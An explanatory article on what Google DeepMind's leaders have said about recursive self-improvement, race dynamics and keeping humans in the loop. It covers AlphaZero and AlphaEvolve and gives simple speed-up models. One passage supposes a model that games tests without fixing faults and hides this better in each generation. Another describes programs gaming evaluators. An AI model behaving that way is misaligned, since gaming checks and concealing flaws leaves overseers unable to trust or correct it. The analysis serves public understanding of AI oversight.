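# Google DeepMind's leaders on self-improving AI and the race to AGI: their warnings and Google's conduct, 2023 to 2026

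## What is recursive self-improvement, and who speaks for Google DeepMind?

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. It builds Gemini, Google's family of large AI models, and created AlphaFold, the system for predicting protein structures that won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a Nobel Prize in 2024. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in April 2023.

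Since the merger, the lab's leaders have warned publicly about AI systems that improve themselves and about companies racing to build them. Google has been in that race throughout. Whether its conduct is consistent with the warnings depends partly on what "self-improvement" means, because people use the word for quite different things, and partly on whose statements commit the lab.

### From coding tools to a closed loop

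Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it better still. The "self" is a series of systems in which each generation of models helps build the next. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, described the process in January 2026 when he shared a stage with Hassabis in Davos. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said that a company makes models that are good at coding and AI research, then uses them to produce the next model sooner.

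How much of the work the models do is a matter of degree, and three degrees are worth keeping apart.

The mildest form of self-improvement is tools that speed up human engineers. An engineer gives a task to a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code towards a goal), reviews the result and decides what to do with it. Amodei said at Davos that some Anthropic engineers no longer write code themselves and only edit the model's. In a May 2026 interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis placed the whole field at about this point when he spoke of "soft self-improvement".

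Automated research under human direction goes further. The system forms hypotheses, runs experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the questions and decide which results go into the next model. A company called Discovery Loop plans to build its business on this. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* reports that the company will start by automating large-scale machine-learning experiments.

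In a closed loop, each generation of AI produces the next with no human step in between. At Davos, Hassabis wondered whether the loop could close "without a human in the loop" and said it was unknown whether it could close fully.

Press reports often blur these degrees. In the May interview, Axios defined recursive self-improvement as systems "capable of materially accelerating their own development" and treated it as a milestone still ahead, although good coding tools arguably meet that definition already. Six months later, Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* used the same term for something Google was already doing, with people overseeing it. "Closing the loop" is also used in two senses. Benjamin Larsen, who introduced the Davos recording for the Forum, explained it as an AI system acting, observing the result and adapting, which any decent coding agent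 does without necessarily improving AI. It helps to ask of any claim about self-improving AI which steps people still carry out.

### Why the last human step matters

Suppose a new model takes a team 100 days of work. AI can do a share *p* of that work, and does it *s* times as fast as people do. The rest goes at the old pace. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits how much extra processors can speed it up. If AI does 80% of a 100-day project ten times as fast, those 80 days shrink to 8, the 20 days of human work stay the same, and the team finishes in 28 days, 3.6 times as fast. If AI can do 99% of the work, the project takes 9.9 days plus 1, and the team finishes 9.2 times as fast.

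At that machine speed, removing the final human day gains very little (10 instead of 9.2). The gain is far larger once the machines get faster:

| Share of the work that AI does | AI works 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If humans do 20% of the work, the whole process can become at most five times as fast, however fast the machines are. If humans do only 1% of the work, or one day in every hundred, and machines do the rest a thousand times as fast, the human day takes up about nine-tenths of the total time. Removing it makes the process eleven times as fast. That may well be the day when somebody reads the test results and decides whether to go on, so the step that slows a lab down most could also be its last chance to stop.

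The table covers one round, but "recursive" refers to repeated rounds. Suppose each generation does the AI's part of the work twice as fast as the last. If every round includes 20 days of human work, successive models take 28, 24, 22 and 21 days, and never fewer than 20. With no human work, they take 10, 5, 2.5 days and so on, and any number of generations would fit inside 20 days.

That last result is not believable, because the example uses made-up values for *p* and *s* and leaves out computing power and every other physical limit. At Davos, Amodei named chips, chip manufacturing and the time a training run takes as limits. Hassabis added that results in coding and mathematics are quick to check, whereas a new chemical compound may need a laboratory experiment, and that robotics puts hardware into the loop. In the formula, such limits have the same effect as slow human steps. If a training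 run takes 10 of the 100 days and cannot be shortened, even a fully closed loop can be at most ten times as fast. The formula also assumes that the machines' work is as good as the people's and that checking it does not take more work as the output grows, and both assumptions are doubtful.

The overall pattern still holds despite these objections. Going from 80% to 99% is a large change, and going from 99% to a closed loop may be a larger one, but only if the machines are already very fast and nothing physical has become the bottleneck.

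### AGI and the "singularity"

Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same definition from an essay that the lab's new institute published in September 2026. The standard is demanding, and at Davos Hassabis counted working robotics as part of it. He has also proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, which is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

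Google has not always defined AGI so strictly. Its post announcing the lab's safety paper described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" (Google, 2025). A system could meet that definition and still fall well short of one that requires "all" cognitive tasks. Legg calls a lower bar "minimal" AGI and gives it a 50% chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Hassabis told Axios in May 2026 that he expected AGI around 2030, perhaps in 2029. The two men may not disagree, since they are predicting different milestones.

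AGI could come before or after a closed self-improvement loop. Hassabis said at Davos that he could see self-improvement working in coding and mathematics, but that in messier fields "you may need AGI itself" to close the loop.

Hassabis uses the word "singularity" more loosely than is usual. Larsen gave the usual sense in the Davos podcast, describing a hypothetical moment at which AI systems can improve themselves faster than humans can understand or control. When Hassabis closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", a listener with Larsen's definition in mind would have heard an announcement that runaway self-improvement was near. But Hassabis told Semafor a few hours later that, as he interprets it, the word means "the era that we're in". At Stanford the same week, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published,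 he explained it as the era in and around the arrival of AGI. He still chose the word deliberately. He admitted to Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative", and said that he wanted governments, economists and the public to hurry up and prepare.

### How a race reduces care

Developers are in a race when each believes that coming second is close to losing. This discourages careful testing, which takes time. Two labs might both prefer that each spend two extra months testing its next model. But a lab that skips the extra tests gains a two-month lead if its rival tests, and avoids falling two months behind if its rival skips them too. Each lab therefore does better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, so neither does them, though both would have preferred that both did. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Hassabis used that term at Stanford, where he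 said that a "defector" who releases early has an advantage, and he described two races stacked on each other, one between companies and one between the United States and China.

The argument's assumptions may not hold. Customers may punish a careless release, which makes skipping the tests less attractive, and the dilemma goes away if the labs can bind each other to test. But self-improvement increases the pressure to skip them. If the leading lab's models also speed up its research, a two-month lead may grow instead of fading, so labs have more to lose by waiting. Zanny Minton Beddoes, who chaired the Davos session, called closing the loop the crux of the winner-takes-all view of AI for roughly this reason.

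### Who speaks for the lab, for Google and for themselves

Outsiders hear most often from Demis Hassabis. Google named him chief executive of Google DeepMind when it announced the 2023 merger, and he held the post until 5 August 2026. He then became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. While he was chief executive, his statements about the lab's plans were more or less the lab's position, but his personal wishes didn't commit Google to anything. He was expressing such a wish when he told the Stanford audience how he would have built AGI if he could have waved a magic wand.

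Since August, Hassabis's statements have had less bearing on how the lab is run. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he wrote that he was handing over day-to-day responsibilities to focus on "the big picture". Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, claims that Hassabis had not really been running the lab day to day even before then. The memo suggests otherwise, since it implies that he still had those responsibilities to hand over. Fortune (2026) takes a position between the two, describing the change as "formalizing" a shift away from daily management. If Peers is even partly right, Hassabis's statements from his last period as chief executive are good evidence of what the lab professed but weaker evidence of how it decided on releases.

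Peers meant Koray Kavukcuoglu, who joined DeepMind in 2012 and became its chief technology officer. In June 2025 he took on a second post as Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to Google's chief executive, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). He has run Google DeepMind since August 2026 as senior vice president, without the title of chief executive. The Decoder lists Gemini development, frontier research, the Gemini app and Google's AI developer platforms among his duties. He is now the person to listen to on what the lab will build and release. In a November 2026 interview he said he still worked very closely with Hassabis, but Morris reports in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* that he conceded Hassabis's priorities had moved away from research on frontier language models.

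Shane Legg, co-founder and Chief AGI Scientist, spoke for the lab in April 2025, when he presented its paper on AGI safety to the press (Axios, *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025). In September 2026 he took on a second role as managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that he directs with Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. Constantin quotes the institute's notice that its pieces "should not be read as Google's official view", so an essay there is its author's opinion, even when the author chairs the lab.

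Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, was the lab's director of frontier safety and governance in 2025. He is a reliable source on the lab's published safety rules. His more general arguments about races and cooperation are best taken as his own, since he is mostly reasoning as a scholar when he makes them.

Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist in the 2023 merger, serving both Google DeepMind and the separate Google Research division. He reported to the head of the company, never to Hassabis. He left in August 2026, after 27 years, to start Discovery Loop with three colleagues. He now speaks for that firm, although Alphabet is an investor in it.

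Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet throughout these years, holds the authority at the parent company. He told the lab's staff about the new leadership in a message that he and Hassabis published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Kavukcuoglu reports to him, so a promise by the lab to slow down would mean little without Pichai's agreement.

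Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Larry Page, has a less clearly defined role. He came back from early retirement unhappy with the company's stumbles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Morris describes him as leading Google's AI efforts. Mint reports that he works alongside researchers at the headquarters in Mountain View. His power comes from being a founder and, with Page, a controlling shareholder of Alphabet. He speaks for himself about AI, but few people at Google can safely ignore him.

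## What danger do its leaders see in a self-improving loop?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and Legg signed it, as did James Manyika of Google, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks. It is the best-known warning that DeepMind's leaders have signed, but it contains nothing about self-improvement.

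The sentence does not specify how AI might kill everyone. People who feared AI-designed viruses and people who feared runaway self-improvement could both sign it, which probably helped the organisers collect so many names. Hassabis and Legg's signatures are good evidence that they took extinction seriously in 2023, but they don't show what either man thought about self-improving loops.

### What Hassabis has said about loops

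By February 2024 Hassabis was publicly discussing an "intelligence explosion" with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could then do the same. The topic list for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Demis Hassabis* includes "the right way to align superhuman AIs and do an intelligence explosion". The wording is Patel's, and it assumes that somebody will cause such an explosion.

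In April 2025 Shah, Irpan and colleagues at the lab published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the safety paper that Legg presented to the press. They thought it plausible that AI systems could start a runaway feedback loop once they automate research. Automated research would produce more AI systems and more efficient ones, which would carry out more automated research. They warned that people would then have few weeks or months to notice a problem and react to it.

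A month later, at Google's developer conference, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Hassabis on stage whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion. The lab had just announced AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves algorithms. Hassabis answered that he was not trying to cause an uncontrolled one. The answer got a laugh, but it fairly described his position. He has never objected to building a self-improvement loop, only to losing control of it. He added that a working loop might speed up progress further, and cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as a reason to think this possible.

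His other warnings that year were more general. In a video interview for Wired (2025), he worried that developers might build the first AI systems unsafely or give them "the wrong value systems", either of which could happen with or without a self-improving loop.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis raised the danger without being asked. He had been wondering whether "this self-improvement loop that we're all working on" could close without a human, and he added that "there are also risks to that kind of system", which he was sure the panel would discuss. The World Economic Forum transcript suggests that it hardly did. Zanny Minton Beddoes promised to come back to the risks, but most of what followed was about jobs, chips and China. When she asked about AI systems that deceive people, Amodei talked about research into what goes on inside a model. Hassabis then named two dangers, neither specific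 to self-improvement: bad actors using the technology for harm, and a race between rival projects that makes it harder for them to make their systems safe. In the last minute, Amodei picked "AI systems building AI systems" as the thing to watch over the coming year, and Hassabis agreed.

He was no more specific in May, when he told Axios that "all the leading labs are quite focused" on recursive self-improvement, that it would speed up research, and that there were "also risks with that type of system". He thought the field had reached only "soft self-improvement" by then. He also included a line about recursively self-improving systems in his July essay on a standards body. In August, ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) presented a video to chess players as an explanation of why he worries about AI "going rogue". He began the video with the danger of bad actors, from individuals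 to nation states.

Hassabis's fullest account of what he fears from a loop comes from a November 2026 episode of the podcast *Masters of Scale*, in which he spoke with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. He had stopped running the lab by then. According to 新浪网's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026), he worried that a closed loop with no human review could push development beyond anyone's control and produce a kind of intelligence that people would struggle to understand. He wanted developers to isolate AI agents, monitor their behaviour and keep the ability to correct or stop them. He also wanted outside specialists to evaluate the models, and the labs to attack each other's systems to find weaknesses.

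This is Hassabis's most specific statement about loops, but it has the weakest source, a Sina repost of a Chinese summary that paraphrases him without quoting him. The summary's author is an admirer who tells readers that Hassabis's predictions come true every time. The substance fits what Hassabis had said before, but the exact wording, including the headline's claim that recursive self-improvement is "very frightening", should be given little weight.

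### Losing control, losing understanding, and the race

These remarks mix several worries, each of which could be true without the others. People might lose the ability to correct or stop the systems. Progress might run ahead of anyone's understanding of what the systems are doing. Competition might also reward whoever closes the loop first, which would push everyone to close it early.

Developers could lose control through a flaw that passes from one model to the next, even if no model rebels. Suppose a model helps to choose the training data for its successor and has a flaw that its developers haven't noticed, such as a habit of making tests pass without fixing the underlying fault. The successor may pick up the same habit and be better at hiding it, and it will then help to train the next model. A human who reviews each model before it helps to train the next has a chance to stop the flaw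 from being passed on.

Human reviewers can still miss flaws, though. If every generation has one serious flaw and reviewers catch such flaws 95% of the time, the probability that at least one gets past them over ten generations is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The numbers are invented, and real flaws would not be independent of each other, but keeping a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it sounds if the loop repeats many times. How much it protects anyone depends on what the human can see and whether that person has the power to say no.

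Researchers need time to understand a new model. If they take 30 days to find out how it misbehaves, they can finish before its successor exists when a new generation arrives every 60 days, but when one arrives every ten days, the lab will have built three more models by the time they report on the first. At Stanford in May 2026, Hassabis said that even without a closed loop, "the pace of the progress is running ahead of the understanding of it", and that the leading scientists would not agree even on a short list of the checks that AI needs, according to the transcript that McDowell published. He blamed the race for part of this. He was talking about AI in general, but a loop would make the same problem worse, a connection that Shah and colleagues had made a year earlier.

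The claim about competition is the least certain. At Stanford, Hassabis used the prisoners' dilemma to describe a company releasing a product before making it safe. An advantage from closing the loop first would instead depend on the leader's research speeding up so much that nobody could catch up. At Davos, it was Minton Beddoes who tied the loop to a winner-takes-all contest.

But he also said at Stanford that people all over the world can use roughly what the frontier labs have, "with a delay of just a few months". If rivals can copy an advance that quickly, closing the loop first may not be worth much. However, the delay he described is between a lab's best work and what the public can use. A company that kept its self-improving models to itself and released only their products might leak much less. Nobody has tested this. Even without proof, labs will hurry if their leaders believe that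 the first to close the loop would win.

### What AlphaZero shows

Hassabis's favourite evidence that self-improvement can work is AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without human games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in enough detail to check how far the example supports that claim.

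It learned by playing against itself:

1. The program starts with a neural network whose settings are random. Given a board position, the network produces a probability *p* for each possible move and a guess *v* at the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program explores 800 lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that have turned out well so far. The number of times it tries each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess.
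3. It picks a move using π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules then settle the result, *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. The program adjusts the network so that next time *p* will be closer to π and *v* closer to *z*. The adjusted network plays the next games.

In symbols, the training tries to make this quantity small:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is large when the network's initial move predictions differ from the search results. The third keeps the network's settings, θ, from growing too large, and *c* sets how strongly it does so.

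The cleverness is in steps 2 and 4 together. Searching makes the program play better than its own instincts, and training then turns the results of the search into instinct, so the next search starts from a stronger position. It worked astonishingly well:

| Game | Games played against itself | Total training time | Time taken to overtake a leading program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
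| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 140 million | 13 days | 30 hours (the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol) |

In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

No human stepped in between one version of the network and the next, so in a narrow sense the loop was closed. But AlphaZero never changed how it learned. Silver and colleagues chose the structure of the network, wrote the search procedure and the formula above, and decided how quickly the settings should change. AlphaZero changed only the numbers inside the network. Training made it far better at playing chess but not at learning it, so if the researchers had wiped the network and started again, it would have needed the same nine hours.

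Recursive self-improvement is supposed to be different in this respect, since each generation of AI improves the process that makes the next. AlphaZero is therefore evidence for a smaller claim, that a system can go from nothing to superhuman skill without human help if it has a quick and reliable test of success. In chess the rules provide that test. Applying them takes almost no computing, and the program can't game them. AlphaZero could play about 1,400 games a second. A lab may need days or weeks of computing to test whether an idea improves its next large model, and the resulting scores can rise without the model becoming more useful or safer.

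MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned how its games worked without being given the rules. It still got its score from the game and its learning method from DeepMind's researchers.

Hassabis concedes much of this. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an interview published from Davos, he said that games are "a lot easier than the messy real world" and that it "remains to be seen" whether such methods will carry over. He also told Hoffman, if 新浪网 is right, that mathematics and code resemble games because they have clear ways to check an answer. This similarity matters because AI research consists largely of mathematics and code.

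### Why the loop might stall

That same week in Davos, Hassabis gave most of his reasons for doubting a fast loop. His best-known reason is that natural science needs experiments, which take time. He raised this on the panel as a theoretical question about how far engineering and mathematics alone can go towards solving the natural sciences.

This is a strong reason to doubt that a self-improving AI would cure every disease within a month, but a weaker reason to doubt the loop itself. The loop needs AI to get better at AI research, and most experiments in that field run on computers. They are slower and more expensive than a game of chess, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one and researchers have to test it at a reasonable scale. But they don't require anyone to grow cells or synthesise a compound. AI could plausibly become very good at improving AI while laboratory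 work still limited the pace of drug discovery.

His second doubt concerns originality. He told the Davos panel that coming up with the right question or hypothesis is "much much harder" than solving a problem someone else has posed, and that there might be "one or two missing ingredients". He told Kantrowitz more bluntly that solving any number of Erdős problems, the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, was still far from true invention. His Einstein Test is meant to detect this gap between solving problems and true invention.

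Hassabis told Kantrowitz in the same conversation that developers could still "wring more juice" out of existing architectures and data, and that there was "plenty of headroom" in techniques they already knew. If he is right about the headroom, a system with no gift for great questions could still improve its successors for some time through thousands of small gains. It would not have to wait for people to supply, for every new generation, an invention as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies today's language models. His doubt would then be much more about how far the loop would go than about whether it would start.

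Continual learning is the third obstacle. A person who solves a problem remembers later how they did it. A language model can use what it looks up within a conversation, but the underlying model stays the same afterwards. In January Hassabis said that a technique for changing the model itself over time "has not been cracked yet". He thought AGI would probably need such a technique, along with better memory and long-term planning, and he leaned towards thinking it would take one or two more big breakthroughs.

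A research loop can partly get around this. AI agents can write down what they find, and developers can train the next model on those notes, so knowledge builds up from model to model even though no single model learns as it works. This is clumsy and slow compared with a colleague who learns on the job. The loop could still run, but only as fast as new models can be trained, which would be a significant limit.

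Hassabis seems to see the missing pieces partly as a second route to AGI. On the Davos panel, he listed continual learning and world models (systems that can predict how their surroundings will behave) as advances the field would still need if self-improvement alone was not enough.

All of this dates from January 2026, when he put AGI five to ten years away. Later that year, in an interview for Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected it within two to three years and said he was "updating nearer and nearer". His definition of AGI requires the originality he had found missing, so either he now thinks the gaps are smaller or he expects somebody to fill them soon. Anyone who cites his January doubts as a reason for calm should also cite the newer forecast.

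### What the others have said

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, has been more direct than Hassabis was when he ran it. In a *Financial Times* interview at the end of November 2026, he credited recursive self-improvement with driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also said that Google would keep human oversight of the process because it was concerned about losing control.

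His promise, as reported in unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), is that Google will not *completely* give up human supervision. A lab where researchers read every result would meet that standard, but so would one where a manager approves each new model in an afternoon. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much the models contribute and did not fully describe the training process, and unwire.hk cautions that his remarks do not mean Gemini can develop its successor alone. It is hard to tell whether something had changed since Hassabis spoke of "soft" self-improvement six months earlier or whether the two men were using different names for much the same thing, though some of both seems likely.

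In 2011, in written answers for the website LessWrong, Shane Legg guessed that people would scale a human-level AI to well beyond human level, and that the AI would probably start improving itself only after that. He considered the speed of that self-improvement unknown. It might be very fast, or hard limits might make that impossible. He named AI as his top risk for the century, ahead of engineered pathogens.

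In October 2023 Legg told Patel that trying to contain a very capable system was probably not a winning strategy, and that developers had to give it sound values from the start. This fits awkwardly with a plan that relies on human oversight, though the two could work together if oversight lets developers check the values while the systems are weak enough to correct. Legg also co-wrote the 2025 safety paper, which warns about a runaway feedback loop. His more recent warning in the *Financial Times*, that capabilities must not advance faster than safety controls, is about AI in general.

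Allan Dafoe, another co-author of that paper, has therefore also named the loop as a danger. But the paper has some thirty authors, so his co-authorship shows only that he was willing to endorse the passage, not how much weight he personally gives it.

Jeff Dean discussed the idea with Patel in February 2025, while he was Google's chief scientist. He placed himself between people who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and people who see nothing to worry about. He thought both groups were too passive, since developers can shape how the world uses AI. Eighteen months later he left Google to start Discovery Loop. He evidently doesn't think automated AI research should be avoided, though automating experiments isn't the same as closing the loop, and someone can do it and still worry about a closed loop.

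Sundar Pichai has spoken more broadly about the danger of AI. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in June 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, he called the underlying risk pretty high but said he was optimistic. He reasoned that the risk would partly correct itself, because the higher it became, the more people everywhere would unite to reduce it.

His argument, which was not about self-improving loops, is weakest when applied to them. People can unite against a danger only after they have seen it and agreed that it is real, which takes years for most dangers. A fast loop would leave them "very little" time to do this, as his company's researchers had warned two months earlier.

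## What has the lab built towards self-improvement, and what rules bind it?

AlphaEvolve, the system that prompted Kantrowitz's question about an intelligence explosion, is the best-documented case of Google using AI to improve its own AI. Google DeepMind announced it on 14 May 2025. The announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes a coding agent in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests check whether the changes help. Google had already used the results in its data centres, chip designs and AI training, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

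The system sped up the training of its own underlying models, which is a kind of self-improvement. How much it improved itself depends on how large the gains were and how much of the work people still did.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve can work on any problem whose solution is a program, provided that a computer can score the solution. The search has five steps:

1. The user describes the problem in ordinary language, supplies a simple program that solves it badly, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score.
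2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs it has so far and shows them to Gemini.
3. Gemini writes altered versions of them.
4. The evaluator runs each new version and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve adds the best working versions to its collection and goes back to step 2.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a paper on using the system in mathematics, compares this loop to natural selection, with Gemini supplying the mutations and the evaluator determining which programs survive. The comparison slightly understates Gemini's role, because mutations in nature are random, while Gemini's are informed by the large amount of code it was trained on.

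Keeping only the top-scoring program each round would be a mistake. Suppose one program scores 80 but can never pass 82, while a quite different one scores 60 but could reach 95 after ten more changes. A search that keeps only the leader would discard the second program in the first round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to computing on encrypted data, names two remedies. One is to evolve several groups of programs separately, as if on islands. The other, called MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a promising but unusual program competes only with similar ones.

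### What Google gained from it

Each job in a data centre needs both processing power and memory, so a machine that has run out of memory may have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines. Google said the rule recovers, on average, 0.7% of the computing power in its enormous worldwide fleet.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. Google said this sped up the kernel, the small program that repeatedly runs this calculation on a chip, by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

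Those two numbers differ because the kernel takes up only part of the training time, an example of Amdahl's law. If that share is *f*, making the kernel 1.23 times as fast saves *f* × (1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.19*f*, of the training time. A total saving of 1% therefore means that *f* was about 5%.

A run that used to take 100 days now takes 99. If each new generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations, and easy savings of this sort would probably run out first. Google also reported that tuning such a kernel now takes days of automatic experiments instead of weeks of expert work. That may matter more in the long run than the 1%, since it frees scarce engineers for other work.

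Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaEvolve changed part of the process that produces its own successor, because it altered how Gemini is trained and the next Gemini can power the next AlphaEvolve. The measured effect of this feedback loop in 2025 was tiny, and the change made training cheaper without making the resulting model more capable.

A year later the lab reported in an update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), that AlphaEvolve's algorithms were in use across critical parts of Google's infrastructure. The update also described uses in science and business, which have little to do with AI improving AI.

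### What people still had to do

Once AlphaEvolve starts, it can produce many generations of programs without human help. People still choose the problem and write the evaluator, which are both harder than they sound.

Suppose an engineer wants a faster matrix multiplication kernel and scores programs only on speed. A program that skips the multiplication and returns zeros will win. If the engineer adds a check on ten worked examples, a program that has stored those ten answers may win. The engineer has to keep tightening the score until only programs that multiply correctly and quickly do well. This is manageable for matrix multiplication because anyone can compute the right answer and compare.

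Specifying the task was much harder for the experts described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery. They spent many months refining their requests, and often noticed they had left something out only when they saw what the system produced. The researchers call this work "intentmaking". They built an interface that helps people set up and watch experiments, to make the human part easier without trying to remove it.

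AlphaEvolve therefore counts as automated research under human direction, although it automates only a small part of research. People decide what is worth improving and what counts as an improvement, and Google's engineers decide whether to use the result. If Gemini also began to choose the problems and write the evaluators, the system would be much closer to a closed loop, even if nothing else changed, and nobody would be checking that the score measured the right thing.

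### AI-written code and Gemini at work

Most of the AI assistance inside Google is for more ordinary work, such as writing code. In October 2024 Pichai told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google put the share at 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

It is easy to read too much into these numbers. Most code at Google has nothing to do with AI research, since the company also maintains search, email and many other products. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's work. Suppose engineers spend 30 days of a 100-day project writing new code and the rest on design, testing, review and meetings. If AI writes three-quarters of the code instantly, it saves 22.5 days and the project goes 1.3 times as fast. If the engineers then need ten extra days to review the AI's code, the project goes only 1.14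 times as fast.

In eighteen months, the share of code that people wrote themselves fell from about three-quarters to a quarter. But as long as engineers assign the tasks and approve the results, this is the mildest degree of self-improvement, and it fits Hassabis's term "soft self-improvement" well.

Google gave more detail on 30 September 2026, when it introduced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. Thousands of its employees were using the model, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*, and agents were helping to translate large programs, some of more than 800,000 lines, from C and C++ into Rust. In one quantum computing example, the model reduced the resources an algorithm needs by 40% compared with a published baseline. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* adds that engineers used it for debugging and algorithm design.

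Both outlets describe a project to save memory in Google's data centres, which freed more than 300 tebibytes (a tebibyte is roughly a trillion bytes). The Indian Express says a team of agents analysed the data centres and applied the changes, and that Google estimated total savings at 500 tebibytes to one pebibyte (1,024 tebibytes). Business Today credits the model only with identifying the improvements. The accounts therefore differ on whether the AI acted as an assistant or as something closer to an autonomous engineer. Both are short news reports of Google's own announcement, so they can't settle the question.

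Translating programs is a task for a coding tool. The memory project and the quantum algorithm look more like automated research in which people chose the goal. None of these examples shows Argon deciding how to build its successor.

### Planning for acceleration

The lab's researchers had already planned for much more than this. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, which introduced the lab's April 2025 safety paper to the public, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote that AGI "could be here within the coming years". In the 145-page paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues based their approach on five assumptions, one of which is the paper's warning about a runaway feedback loop.

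They assumed that AI would keep developing along roughly its current lines, that its abilities would not stop at the human level, and that nobody knew when powerful systems would arrive, though 2030 was plausible. They also assumed "approximate continuity", meaning that abilities grow without big sudden jumps as developers put in more computing power and research.

Ruling out sudden jumps is consistent with their warning that progress may run away, because progress can be gradual relative to research inputs and still speed up over calendar time. Suppose that ten equal steps of research take a model from harmless to dangerous. Testers who examine the model after every step can see the danger approaching, whether the steps take ten years or ten weeks. But in ten weeks they have to finish each round of tests in seven days.

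Whether the calendar really shrinks like that depends on whether better AI speeds up research faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. Growth economists have a simple model of this. Let *K* be all the research done so far and *A* the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that

*A* = *K*^*r*

so that doubling the total research multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. If AI does all the research, the amount done each month is proportional to *A*. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before:

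| Value of *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

The loop speeds up only if *r* is above 1. Below that, it slows down even though AI does all the work, so full automation isn't enough for an explosion. Nobody knows the value of *r* for AI research with any confidence. The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need, and including them would slow the loop in every row of the table.

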